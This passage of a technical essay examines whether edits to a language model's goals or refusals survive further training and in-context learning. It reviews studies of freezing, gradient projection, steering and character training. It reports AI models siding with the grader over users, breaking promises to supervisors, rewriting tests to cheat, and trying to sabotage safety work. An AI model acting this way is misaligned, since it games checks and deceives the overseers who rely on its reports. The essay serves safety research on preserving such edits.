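Before release, users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. If training on user approval weakens an honesty edit, the damage will look like an improvement on a test that measures approval, so the developer needs a separate test of honesty.

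### Training that favours the grader

Automatic graders can create a similar pressure without users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and taught the other the reverse.

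In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless choices of coding style across 14 sets of tasks. As training went on, the model sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law, while the balance among those three changed comparatively little.

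The increase was uneven, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. All of this evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming problems, and the invented documents may have had side effects. A separate comparison supports the link with exploitable rewards. After gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat by rewriting its tests, the grader's supposed preferences shifted one of its style choices by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 to 15 points.

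If reinforcement learning builds up reward-seeking, it could also rebuild it after an edit. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic result that comes close to testing the first premise of the erosion argument. Steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. An edit with the same effect would leave room for further training to raise the reward again. But the result doesn't show how fast the reward would recover, or whether the model would go back to thinking about the grader or get better at the tasks. Closing the loopholes in those tasks would presumably weaken the pressure to return to reward-seeking.

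### Why reinforcement learning may spare an edit

Reinforcement learning left both of Glass and colleagues' edits almost fully effective, and one possible reason is that it directly strengthens only behaviour the model produces. This is a hypothesis, and their experiment was not designed to test it. Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, which estimates how to raise the average reward J from actions the model has taken:

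∇J = average of R(a) ∇log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, R(a) is its reward, and the average is over actions sampled from the model. If an edit has fully suppressed a behaviour, no sampled action shows it, so reward can't strengthen it. Similarly, in a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait could not rise or fall if none of the possible answers displayed it.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because its examples can show behaviour the model never produces. Suppose a single number z sets the share q of answers that show the old behaviour, with q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and that the old behaviour earns one more point of reward than the new. With plain gradient steps, reinforcement learning raises z by an average amount proportional to q(1 − q), while training on a demonstration of the old behaviour raises it in proportion to 1 − q. The demonstration therefore raises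 z about 17 times as much at q = 0.06, the average refusal rate after Glass and colleagues' edit, and 10,000 times as much at q = 0.0001.

Glass and colleagues used only the prompts from their reinforcement learning dataset, so any refusals could come only from the edited models. Their results are consistent with the hypothesis, but other explanations are possible. Edited Qwen3-14B still refused some harmful prompts, so the reward could have reinforced those refusals, but its refusal rate barely rose. Harmful prompts may have been too rare, or the learning rate too low.

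Complete suppression is also unlikely, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so a behaviour that appears once in a million responses would still appear about 400 times a day. *Physics of RL* studies a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking starts out rare. When reward-seeking was made rarer, more diverse training could offset the change, and reward-seeking still came to dominate.

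A more basic objection is that a model's behaviours share weights, so rewarding one can change another that never appeared in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which models learned to exploit their rewards and, at about the same point in training, began trying to sabotage safety work. Rewarding other behaviours could likewise bring back one that an edit had suppressed.

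Exploration would weaken any remaining protection, because the old behaviour is more likely to appear and earn a reward if a developer samples answers more randomly or collects many answers to each prompt. Users can also prompt the old behaviour, for instance by asking a model edited for brevity to explain something at length. Demonstrations would bypass the protection altogether. Training on code that users have corrected counts as using demonstrations, even if the rest of the training relies on rewards.

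### Adding character training during deployment

A developer could also deliberately add a signal that reinforces the edit. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests regular character training for models whose weights change during deployment, because live work can reward the wrong habits, much as paying people by the billable hour can make them less honest about their time. Character training teaches a model the traits and values its developer wants. A model on a cycle like Cursor's might receive a little of this training each day before its next release.

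Jagadeesh and colleagues come closest to testing this. They replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 evaluations, and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant improvement on the ten evaluations they checked, so the reward mattered more than the topics.

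The benefits also spread beyond the training material. A model whose extra 5% covered only health improved on 17 of 19 evaluations in other areas, including tests for cheating on coding tasks. Anthropic also found that teaching a model why some actions are better than others, or giving it richer descriptions of its character, worked better than demonstrations alone. This matters once a model is in use, because a developer can't write examples for every situation where the old behaviour might return.

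The amount of character training an edit needs depends on how strongly the other training data opposes it. If character examples make up 5% of the data and all the rest opposes the edit, each character example must push 19 times as hard as an ordinary one to balance the opposition. If only 0.1% of the other examples oppose the edit, and each pushes as hard as a character example, the character examples together push about 50 times as hard as the opposing ones. This assumes that the opposing examples all push about equally hard and that character training affects the same behaviour as the edit.

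Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't alternate character training with live updates, as the proposal calls for. Their model did lose less of its good behaviour than a comparison model when they later trained it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a broad misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the comparison model. But the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, so any long run of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. The experiment also showed a drawback, as refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

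Daily character training could also be too infrequent, since at Cursor's fastest pace it would come before only about one release in five. Soubki and colleagues suggest a correction that could apply at every step, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows the unwanted trait. This requires reliably recognising the trait in each answer, which is easier for length than for honesty.

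Character training may also preserve the edited behaviour without preserving the edit. For example, if it teaches honesty through other weights, the model could stay honest even after the edit stopped having any effect. A developer who cares only about behaviour might accept that, but it would be less reassuring if the edit was meant to change a motive that behavioural training couldn't reach.

Reward-seeking is the hardest case, because character training that uses rewards also has a grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that training a reward-seeking model to behave well may teach it only what the grader rewards in those situations. Jagadeesh and colleagues found less cheating on coding tasks after their training, but a model could cheat less because it expects the grader to penalise cheating. To test for this, a developer could give copies of the model opposite beliefs about the grader,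 as Højmark and colleagues did, and check whether the copies differ in honesty.

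## Protecting edited components during further training

Character training adds data that support an edit. A developer can also change the training procedure by freezing some layers, removing part of each gradient, skipping some examples, or steering the model's activations while it trains. Researchers have tested these methods on facts, refusal and personas, but not on edited goals.

### Freezing the edited layers

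To freeze a layer, the developer sets its learning rate to zero while the other layers keep learning. An edit stored there keeps its exact values. Two studies of knowledge edits seem to disagree about whether the model then keeps the edited fact. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that freezing helps. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compared 232 configurations and reported that training only the unedited layers destroyed more edits than training every layer. Their tests of freezing differed in almost every respect:

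| | Wen and Zhang | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Llama2-7B |
| Editing method | ROME, or fine-tuning one layer on the new fact | AlphaEdit |
| Facts edited in each model | 1 (50 facts in all) | 100 or 1,000 |
| Edited layers | Layer 1 or layer 10 | Layers 4 to 8 |
| Layers trained afterwards | Only late layers, or a window of five | All except the edited five |
| An edit survives if | The new answer is the model's top choice, ignoring filler words | The new answer is more probable than the original |

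In their first test, Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 and then trained only the layers beyond a threshold (10, 20, 30 or 40 of 48). More edits survived at higher thresholds. When only the layers after 40 were trained, the model kept edited facts about as well as unedited ones. In the second test, they edited layer 10 and trained a window of five layers, whose position they varied. The fewest edits survived when the window was centred on layer 10. Since the windows were all the same size, the location of the training must have mattered.

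Cheng and colleagues report these survival rates for Llama2:

| | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| After training all layers | 98.0% | 90.6% |
| After training only the edited layers | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| After training only the unedited layers | 72.0% | 60.3% |

The second row is probably wrong. Its figures are identical to those in the paper's main results for a different model, GPT2-XL, after fine-tuning with DoRA (a variant of LoRA). For Llama2 with the same editing and fine-tuning methods, the main results list 61.0% and 56.9%. Compared with those figures, freezing the edited layers preserved 11 more percentage points of the edits in one case and 3 in the other. Full-parameter fine-tuning preserved even fewer edits, 48.0% and 48.6%. Cheng and colleagues don't mention an error, and a later version of the paper repeats the conclusion, but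 their numbers seem to support a small benefit from freezing.

Even so, freezing protected far fewer edits in Llama2 than in GPT-2 XL. Differences in how survival was measured can't explain this, because Cheng and colleagues used the more lenient measure for Llama2. A model with no preference between the two answers would score about 50% on that measure, so 60.3% could mean that most of the edits' effect had gone. The number of edits may matter more, since Wen and Zhang also found that facts edited ten at a time survived less well than facts edited one at a time.

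Another possible reason is that Cheng and colleagues kept training layers 1 to 3, which feed the edited layers. A knowledge edit makes a matrix respond to a particular pattern of activations. If earlier layers start to produce a different pattern, the frozen matrix may no longer give the new answer. In their first test, Wen and Zhang also froze everything before the edit.

The choice of model and editing method can matter more than freezing. In Cheng and colleagues' main results, full-parameter fine-tuning cut the success rate of 100 edits made with MEMIT from 86% to 23% in Llama2, but only from 99% to 98% in GPT-J. In GPT2-XL, MEMIT's edits remained intact, while AlphaEdit's success rate fell from 97% to 18%. A developer can't assume that a protection that works for one combination of model and editing method will work for another.

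When further training undid an edit, the old fact often did not return. Wen and Zhang used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 with 99% probability. After two epochs of training on unrelated web text, the model's most probable answer was Intel, and the true answer, Microsoft, was not among the top three. If goal edits fail in the same way, further training could leave a model with neither its old goal nor the new one.

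### Removing part of each gradient

Gradient projection lets every layer keep learning but removes the part of each update that would disturb something the developer wants to keep. To protect an edit e, one subtracts the component of the gradient g that lies along it:

g̃ = g − e (g · e) / ‖e‖²

If the edit is e = (2, 0) and the gradient is g = (0.3, −1), removing the gradient's component along the edit leaves (0, −1). The training step then changes the second weight but not the first, which holds the edit. Some versions, such as SafeGrad, remove the component only when it conflicts with what they protect.

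Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so it can reintroduce what the projection removed. Projecting Adam's final step is therefore safer than projecting the gradient.

Projecting along the edit itself would probably have achieved little in the experiments of Glass and colleagues, where behaviour returned although training had reversed less than 1% of the edit. It makes more sense to protect the directions that the behaviour depends on. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, do this for safety over several rounds of fine-tuning. Their method trains LoRA adapters and has four steps:

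1. Compute the gradient for each of 500 examples of safe behaviour, and find the few directions in each layer along which these gradients are largest. About eight directions account for 90% of their variance.
2. Remove most of the component along those directions from every gradient of the new task. The removal is strictest in the layers that matter most for safety.
3. Add a penalty when the model's outputs on the safety examples change.
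4. After each round, test the model on 200 harmful prompts. If its refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%, train briefly on safety examples. Then update the protected directions for the next round.

The first step averages g gᵀ, the outer product of each example's gradient with itself. Opposite gradients don't cancel in this average as they would if the gradients were averaged directly, so the method can find sensitive directions even when safety training has brought the average gradient close to zero.

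Guo, Wu and Yiu fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. The safety score in the table averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias. "Mixed-in safety data" means that safety examples made up 10% of each training set.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
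| Mixed-in safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Four other baselines scored between 48.7 and 61.3 after the third round. SafeAnchor slowed the decline but did not stop it. If its score kept falling by 2 points a round, it would drop about 40 points in 20 rounds. Guo, Wu and Yiu also warn that a long series of tasks could use up the directions still free for learning.

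Strict projection reduced how much the model improved on the new tasks. After three rounds, standard LoRA had raised the average score on these tasks from 38.2 to 62.7. Strict projection alone raised it to 58.3, about 18% less improvement, and the full method raised it to 61.4, about 5% less. Relaxing the projection improved safety as well as task performance, which is surprising because the relaxed version lets through more of the gradient expected to do harm.

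To adapt this to an edited goal, a developer would need several hundred examples of the model clearly acting on that goal, which would be much harder to collect than examples of refusals.

### Choosing examples that disturb the model less

Bach and colleagues need no examples of the behaviour they want to protect. Their method first discards the examples with unusually high or low loss, about a third of each batch. It then computes each remaining example's gradient size and trains only on the examples closest to the median, which make up 20% of the original batch.

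They fine-tuned three models on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that succeeded, averaged over the four stages:

| Model | All examples | Random 20% | Medium gradients | Smallest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 13.3% |
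| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

The random sample shows that training on less data explains only part of the benefit. Limiting the size of every gradient hardly helped, reducing the share only to 31.2% in Qwen2.5. The benefit therefore seems to depend on which examples the model trains on. Many of the harmful examples asked for a short answer where the model would normally have given a long one.

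The models trained on medium gradients learned the tasks about as well as the ones trained on everything, or better. Choosing the smallest gradients made the models even safer but lowered task accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with medium gradients. Selecting the gradients adds 51% to the computation.

This method might miss the examples that threaten a particular edit, because a large gradient doesn't always point against the edit. A developer who knows the edit could rank examples by g · e instead, but that would protect only against direct reversal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, even the harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data removed much of a model's refusal training. Filtering can also discard the examples that are most useful for the new training. If a company fine-tunes a model to give short answers, the examples with large gradients may be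 the ones that teach it to do so.

### Changing what training teaches

Preventative steering leaves the weights and the data as they are. The developer adds the direction for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. It seems odd to protect a model from a trait by adding it, but a one-dimensional example shows how this can work. Let m be the strength of the trait in the model, let ε be the amount added, and suppose the training data show the trait at strength 1. If the loss is ½(m + ε − 1)², each gradient step adds

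η (1 − m − ε)

to m. Suppose an edit has set m to zero. With no steering, training pushes m back up. With ε = 1, the steering already supplies what the data call for, so training leaves m alone. With ε = 2, it supplies too much, and training pushes m below zero.

Inoculation prompting is meant to limit how much a model learns an unwanted trait from its training data. The developer adds a prompt to each training example telling the model to show the trait, and leaves the prompt out once the model is in use. The prompt already accounts for much of the behaviour in the data, so training has less effect on how the model acts without the prompt.

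*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering with inoculation prompts by training Qwen2.5-7B on answers written in an "evil" persona. A language model then scored the trained model's new answers for evil from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary training, 33.3 with preventative steering and 31.6 with inoculation prompts. Steering with a random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, and neither did random or neutral prompts.

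The measured gradients roughly match the one-dimensional example. Without protection, the gradient pushed activations towards the evil direction (an average cosine of 0.012). Steering reversed the push (−0.021), and inoculation prompts nearly eliminated it (0.002). Steering could also weaken a trait the model already had. When Grant and colleagues trained an already evil model on more evil data, steering left its score 61 points lower than ordinary training did, whereas their usual set of three inoculation prompts made a difference of less than 1 point. Steering might therefore help restore an edit that had begun to fail, though they didn't test this.

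Another of their experiments raises a problem for gradient projection. During one epoch of training, they changed the part of the gradient that acts along the evil direction at every layer. The model scored 90.0 for the trait when they left that part alone, 89.6 when they removed it, and 0.5 when they forced it to push against the trait. With that part removed, the model still learned the trait from the rest of the gradient, so blocking a single direction may not protect an edit even if the block works perfectly.

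Both methods can interfere with harmless learning. In one test, every evil training answer was also in capital letters. An unprotected model learned to write 99% of its text in capitals. Grant and colleagues chose moderate settings at which a protected model still learned to write about half its text in capitals. Stronger settings blocked the evil persona almost completely, but also blocked the capitals. Protection also varied between models and traits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with inoculation prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering lowered the hallucination score only from 99 to 86.

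Concept ablation fine-tuning does the reverse of preventative steering. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) searched a model's activations for directions linked to unwanted concepts, such as crime or violence. They removed these directions from the activations and gradients throughout fine-tuning, so the model had to learn the task without them. After fine-tuning, the model ran with nothing removed.

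They tested this on models that learn to write insecure code and then start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ablation made such answers 18 times rarer in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 6 times rarer in a Mistral model with 24 billion, and both still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples did not work as well, and among models that wrote insecure code equally often, those trained with ablation gave far fewer harmful answers, so the drop wasn't just a result of learning less.

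Adding a direction and removing one could both protect a model because the training data differed. A model could learn to write insecure code without being harmful in general, so it did not need the removed concepts. The evil answers showed the unwanted trait directly, and Goodfire's warning that a model will find another way to express a blocked concept applies most clearly to data like these. kh4dien and colleagues acknowledge that a model might work around the removed directions or learn a different bad habit that nobody had looked for. Their method also depends on finding the right directions, which takes a lot of manual work.

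### Why a frozen edit can stop working

A frozen component keeps its values, but the rest of the network can learn to ignore it or compensate for it. In the earlier example, the model's output is ab, and an edit cuts a from 6 to 3 while b is 1. If the developer freezes a, training raises b to 2 and the output returns to 6, so the edit no longer affects the output even though a is still 3.

Large models can also lose safe behavior when only adapters are trained. Standard LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged, but one round of training on medical questions lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score by 13 points. Grant and colleagues also trained only adapters, and their unprotected model became almost completely evil.

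Freezing worked well for Wen and Zhang partly because they had removed all training text that contained key words from the edited facts. Training therefore did not reward the old facts or push the later layers to override the edit. Freezing can prevent accidental damage to an edit under these conditions. Glass and colleagues' training data contained refusals, which rewarded the old behaviour. Freezing the edited matrices would probably not have kept refusal from returning, since training had barely changed the edit.

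A developer could freeze the later layers as well, so that they can't learn to override the edit. The earlier layers could still change the edited component's inputs. Freezing those layers too would prevent that, but then the model couldn't learn anything.

The value of protection therefore depends on what the model learns from the new data. If training on them disturbs an edit only as a side effect, freezing a few layers or filtering examples may preserve the edit while barely reducing new learning. Wen and Zhang needed more epochs to reach the same performance when they froze more layers, and Cheng and colleagues' models scored 1 point lower on the new tasks with 100 edits and 8.5 points lower with 1,000. If training on the new data rewards the behaviour that the edit removed, the developer has to change what the model learns from them, and stronger protection is likely to block some useful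 learning too.

Redoing the edit after each round of training often takes less compute than protecting it during training, since SafeAnchor adds about 18% to every training step, but it leaves the model unprotected until the new edit is in place. Protecting the edit during training is most useful when new versions appear every few hours, because the developer may not have time to search for a new direction and test it before each release.

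## In-context learning as an implicit weight update

Freezing layers and filtering gradients protect an edit against changes to the weights. But a model whose weights are all frozen still adapts to its prompt, and several theories describe this adaptation as gradient descent inside the network. If these theories are right, a long prompt might affect an edit as further training does, and freezing the weights would offer less protection than it seems to.

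### How an attention layer can take a gradient step

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Earlier text can therefore influence a later token only through attention. The attention layer computes a key and a value for each earlier token and a query for the current one. It then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query.

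von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that this sum can equal the result of a gradient step. They used linear attention, a simplified kind in which the weight on each value is just the dot product of its key with the query. The prompt lists N inputs xᵢ with their targets yᵢ, followed by a new input x. Suppose a linear model M predicts y as Mx. One step of gradient descent on half the average squared error changes M by

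ΔM = −(η/N) Σ (Mxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

If M starts at zero, its prediction for the new input after this step is

ΔM x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The right-hand side is what a linear attention layer computes when the targets are the values, the inputs are the keys and the new input is the query. Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, the new input is 3, and η is 0.2. Gradient descent moves M from 0 to 1, so the model predicts 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6. The attention layer computes 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 3. Additional layers can perform more steps of gradient descent.

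von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single linear attention layer on randomly generated regression problems, without telling it how to solve them. Its predictions matched those of one gradient step almost perfectly. They expected the result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in full transformers.

Language models use softmax attention, which makes the attention weights positive and has them add up to one. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, extended the construction to softmax attention and to classification problems. In their version, the step size depends on the query and is smaller when many examples lie close to it. Their trained one-layer networks behaved much like the construction, though the problems were still synthetic.

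In both constructions, the gradient step changes a small temporary model that exists only in the activations and starts from zero or another fixed value. The network's own weights, where an edit to its goals would be made, stay the same. These results show that a frozen network can learn a new task from its prompt, but they don't show that it relearns an old goal.

### A theorem about context and weights

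Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, connect context to the network's own weights. Let W be the first weight matrix of the MLP that follows an attention layer. For a token x, let A be the attention layer's output when some part Y of the context is missing, and let δA be the change in that output when Y is present. In a block without skip connections, including Y has exactly the same effect on x as leaving it out and adding this matrix to W:

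ΔW = (W δA) Aᵀ / ‖A‖²

Since AᵀA = ‖A‖², multiplying ΔW by A gives W δA, so (W + ΔW)A = W(A + δA). The changed matrix therefore gives the same output for the old input, A, as the original matrix gives for the new input, A + δA.

ΔW has rank one, so its output always lies along a single direction, W δA. It is the smallest change to W that gives the MLP the same input as the context would, and it does not affect how W responds to vectors at right angles to A.

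Suppose W is the two-by-two identity matrix, A = (1, 0) and δA = (0, 1). W outputs (1, 0) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The formula gives a ΔW whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the second row and first column. Adding ΔW to W gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which maps (1, 0) to (1, 1) without the context.

Real transformers have skip connections, which carry the attention layer's output around the MLP as well as through it, so the equivalence needs a second change that adds δA to the bias at the end of the block. Dherin and colleagues call both changes implicit because the computer never calculates them when it runs the model.

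In a test of the theorem on a 10-layer transformer trained on regression problems, the outputs with the context and with the changed weights agreed to about one part in a million. The implicit updates and ordinary fine-tuning of the MLP on the same examples reduced the error at a similar rate, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every token position, to blocks beyond the first, and to the arrangement of normalisation layers that most current models use. Its experiments also covered only regression.

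Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, then studied language models, including Gemma 3 and Falcon. They asked Gemma for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and changed the weights to compensate. At high numerical precision, the changed model always chose the same token as the original model with the prompt. At the lower precision common in practice, it chose the same token 87.5% of the time, and a more stable version of the formula for the weight changes raised this to 100%. The researchers had to recalculate the weight changes for every token.

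### Whether the implicit update is gradient descent

The theorem is exact, but that doesn't make in-context learning a kind of training. Dherin and colleagues show that as a context grows one token at a time, the resulting sequence of implicit weights can be written as gradient descent. They also point out that this is true of any sequence of weights. For example, a weight that goes from 0 to 5 and then to −3 is following gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 if the loss is −5w for the first step and 8w for the second. Each loss is made up to fit its step, so we can't use either to work out what the weight was moving towards.

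The theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights, which can't do useful in-context learning. Dherin and colleagues argue that the interesting part is the form of each step, which measures how much the new token changes the attention layer's output. Their comparison with fine-tuning is better evidence of learning than the algebra, but it comes from a network trained specifically to solve regression problems in its prompt.

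Goldwaser and colleagues also note that infinitely many weight updates would reproduce the same output, and that in theory one could put the whole effect of the context into the last layer. They chose small rank-one changes spread over all the layers because these are easier to interpret. They say the equivalence doesn't show that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

### Tests on pretrained language models

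Von Oswald and colleagues showed that some set of transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a prompt. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) point out in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that this does not imply that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. At the size of LLaMa-7B, the key and query matrices in the earlier construction would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the model's real matrices are much less sparse. The earlier networks were also trained only on lists of examples, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text.

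Shen and colleagues' most direct objection is that a language model's answer can change when the examples in its prompt are rearranged, whereas gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order. This rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent, though not with every method that processes examples one at a time. They also found that, in LLaMa-7B, putting examples in the prompt changed the model's output probabilities differently from fine-tuning on the same examples.

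*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a report by Dai and colleagues that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning in real language models. The original similarity score had a flaw that could give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25. With a corrected score, on which 1 means that the two changes point the same way, a trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five tasks, while an untrained model scored between 0.04 and 0.18. On a second measure, based on which tokens the model attended to, the trained model did better on three of the five tasks, so the evidence is not entirely against a resemblance.

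Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that when a model reads its prompt, each layer's output depends only on the layers before it, whereas in fine-tuning, the gradient for each layer also depends on the layers after it. They tried a form of gradient descent that updates each layer using only information available at that layer. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second, but both scores were still low.

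Newer tests have mostly supported the critics. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), two of whom had raised the order objection, compared activations in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models given examples in the prompt with those in copies fine-tuned on the same examples. The activations were more alike near the first and last layers than in the middle ones, where the researchers expected the model to process the examples as a group.

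The same experiments show that an extra training step can bring fine-tuning closer to in-context learning. When the researchers trained a model to imitate its own in-context activations before fine-tuning it as usual, its activations became much more similar to those produced by the prompt. With only four examples of film-review sentiment, this step raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy from 65% to 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently misses something that the model does with examples in its prompt, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning and in-context learning are the same process.

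In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared three language models with two simple classifiers given the same examples: logistic regression, which learns by gradient descent, and a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the most common label among the examples most similar to the new case. The language models agreed slightly more often with the nearest-neighbour method. Logistic regression is a very simple stand-in for gradient descent, so a more complex one might have agreed more closely with the language models.

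When the examples were less relevant to the question, the language models no longer behaved like either classifier and were more accurate than both. With ten examples of film-review sentiment, GPT-4o-mini was right 92% of the time, compared with 72% to 73% for the classifiers. Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that the models were relying instead on knowledge stored in their weights. If so, an edit to those weights would matter most when the prompt provides little useful information.

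Some evidence does suggest that in-context learning works like a gradient step. If so, surprising examples should have larger effects, because a gradient step is larger when the model's prediction was further off. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) summarises experiments from 2025 that found this pattern in language models. A model that has just read "gave a book to her" becomes more likely to use the same sentence structure, and the effect is stronger if the verb doesn't usually appear in that structure.

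Zhou and colleagues then looked for the source of this effect in Llama models. They recorded activations after such sentences and added them to the model's activations on a new sentence without the context. The recorded activations contained information about how surprising the earlier sentence had been, but the model did not use it to choose a structure. In-context learning may still respond to errors in some other way, since the added activations reproduced only part of the context's effect.

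Gradient descent is therefore a loose analogy for in-context learning in language models. The rank-one formula is more useful here because it is exact whether or not the model is learning anything.

### How context differs from real training

Training and context differ in what they optimise. Training lowers a loss that the developer chose, while attention in von Oswald and colleagues' construction lowers the error on the examples in the prompt. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) consider prompts that list a model's earlier answers with their scores. They prove that attention can weight these answers by score much as reinforcement learning would, although the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. None of these theories includes the loss from the model's original training.

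This weakens the erosion argument considerably, because nothing makes a prompt counteract an edit just because the edit raises the training loss. A prompt full of refusals could counteract an edit that removed refusal. A prompt about arithmetic would be unlikely to, though it could still accidentally move the activations in an unhelpful direction.

The effect of a context also doesn't carry over to a new conversation without that text, because each implicit update starts from the original matrix W and depends on everything in the current prompt. Even within one conversation, the effect may level off. In the regression experiments of Dherin and colleagues, each further example changed the implicit weights by less and less. Training on new data, by contrast, can keep moving the weights in the same direction for as long as it continues.

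A developer can make the change permanent, but this takes deliberate work. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) combined the updates for many tokens into one lasting change to the weights of Gemma 3 1B. Without the instruction, the changed model could add and multiply lists of numbers as well as the original could with it, but it named capital cities with 48% accuracy, compared with 79% for the original with the instruction. Doing this to a deployed model would update its weights, so the model would no longer be frozen.

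Accuracy is lost because implicit updates depend on the query. The same context produces a different ΔW for each token that follows it, whereas training produces one set of weights that the model uses for every input. A context could therefore bring back an old behaviour in answer to one question but not the next, and a test with a few questions might miss it.

If z is the vector that feeds into W and s is the slope of the loss with respect to each entry of Wz, a gradient step changes W by −η s zᵀ. The vector s can point in any direction, including one that an edit has removed from W's output, so training can restore that direction. The implicit update has W δA in place of s. Because W δA is itself an output of W, a context can only change the output in directions that the edited W can still produce.

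### What follows for an edit

None of these papers studies an edited goal, so this is an inference from the algebra that nobody appears to have tested. In the two-dimensional example, suppose an edit removes the direction (0, 1) from W, leaving a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The context still changes the attention layer's output by δA = (0, 1), but W δA is now zero, so the implicit update is also zero. The matrix outputs (1, 0) with or without the context.

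If the context had instead changed the attention output by (0.5, 1), the implicit update would not be zero. The matrix would output (1.5, 0), so the context would have an effect, but only along the direction that the edit did not change.

If the developer edited only W, a skip connection undoes this protection by carrying δA = (0, 1) around the MLP and into the block's output. To prevent this, the developer also has to remove the direction from the matrix that produces the attention layer's output, so that δA cannot point that way.

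This suggests a more general result, which doesn't need the theorem. For each token, the running vector h that the layers add to is a sum of terms, one for each matrix that has written to it so far:

h = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + Wₖzₖ

The first term comes from the token's embedding, the vector that represents it when it enters the network. Now suppose the developer has removed a direction d from all these matrices with the embedded steering formula, so that dᵀW = 0 for each of them. Ignoring biases,

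dᵀh = (dᵀW₁)z₁ + (dᵀW₂)z₂ + … + (dᵀWₖ)zₖ = 0

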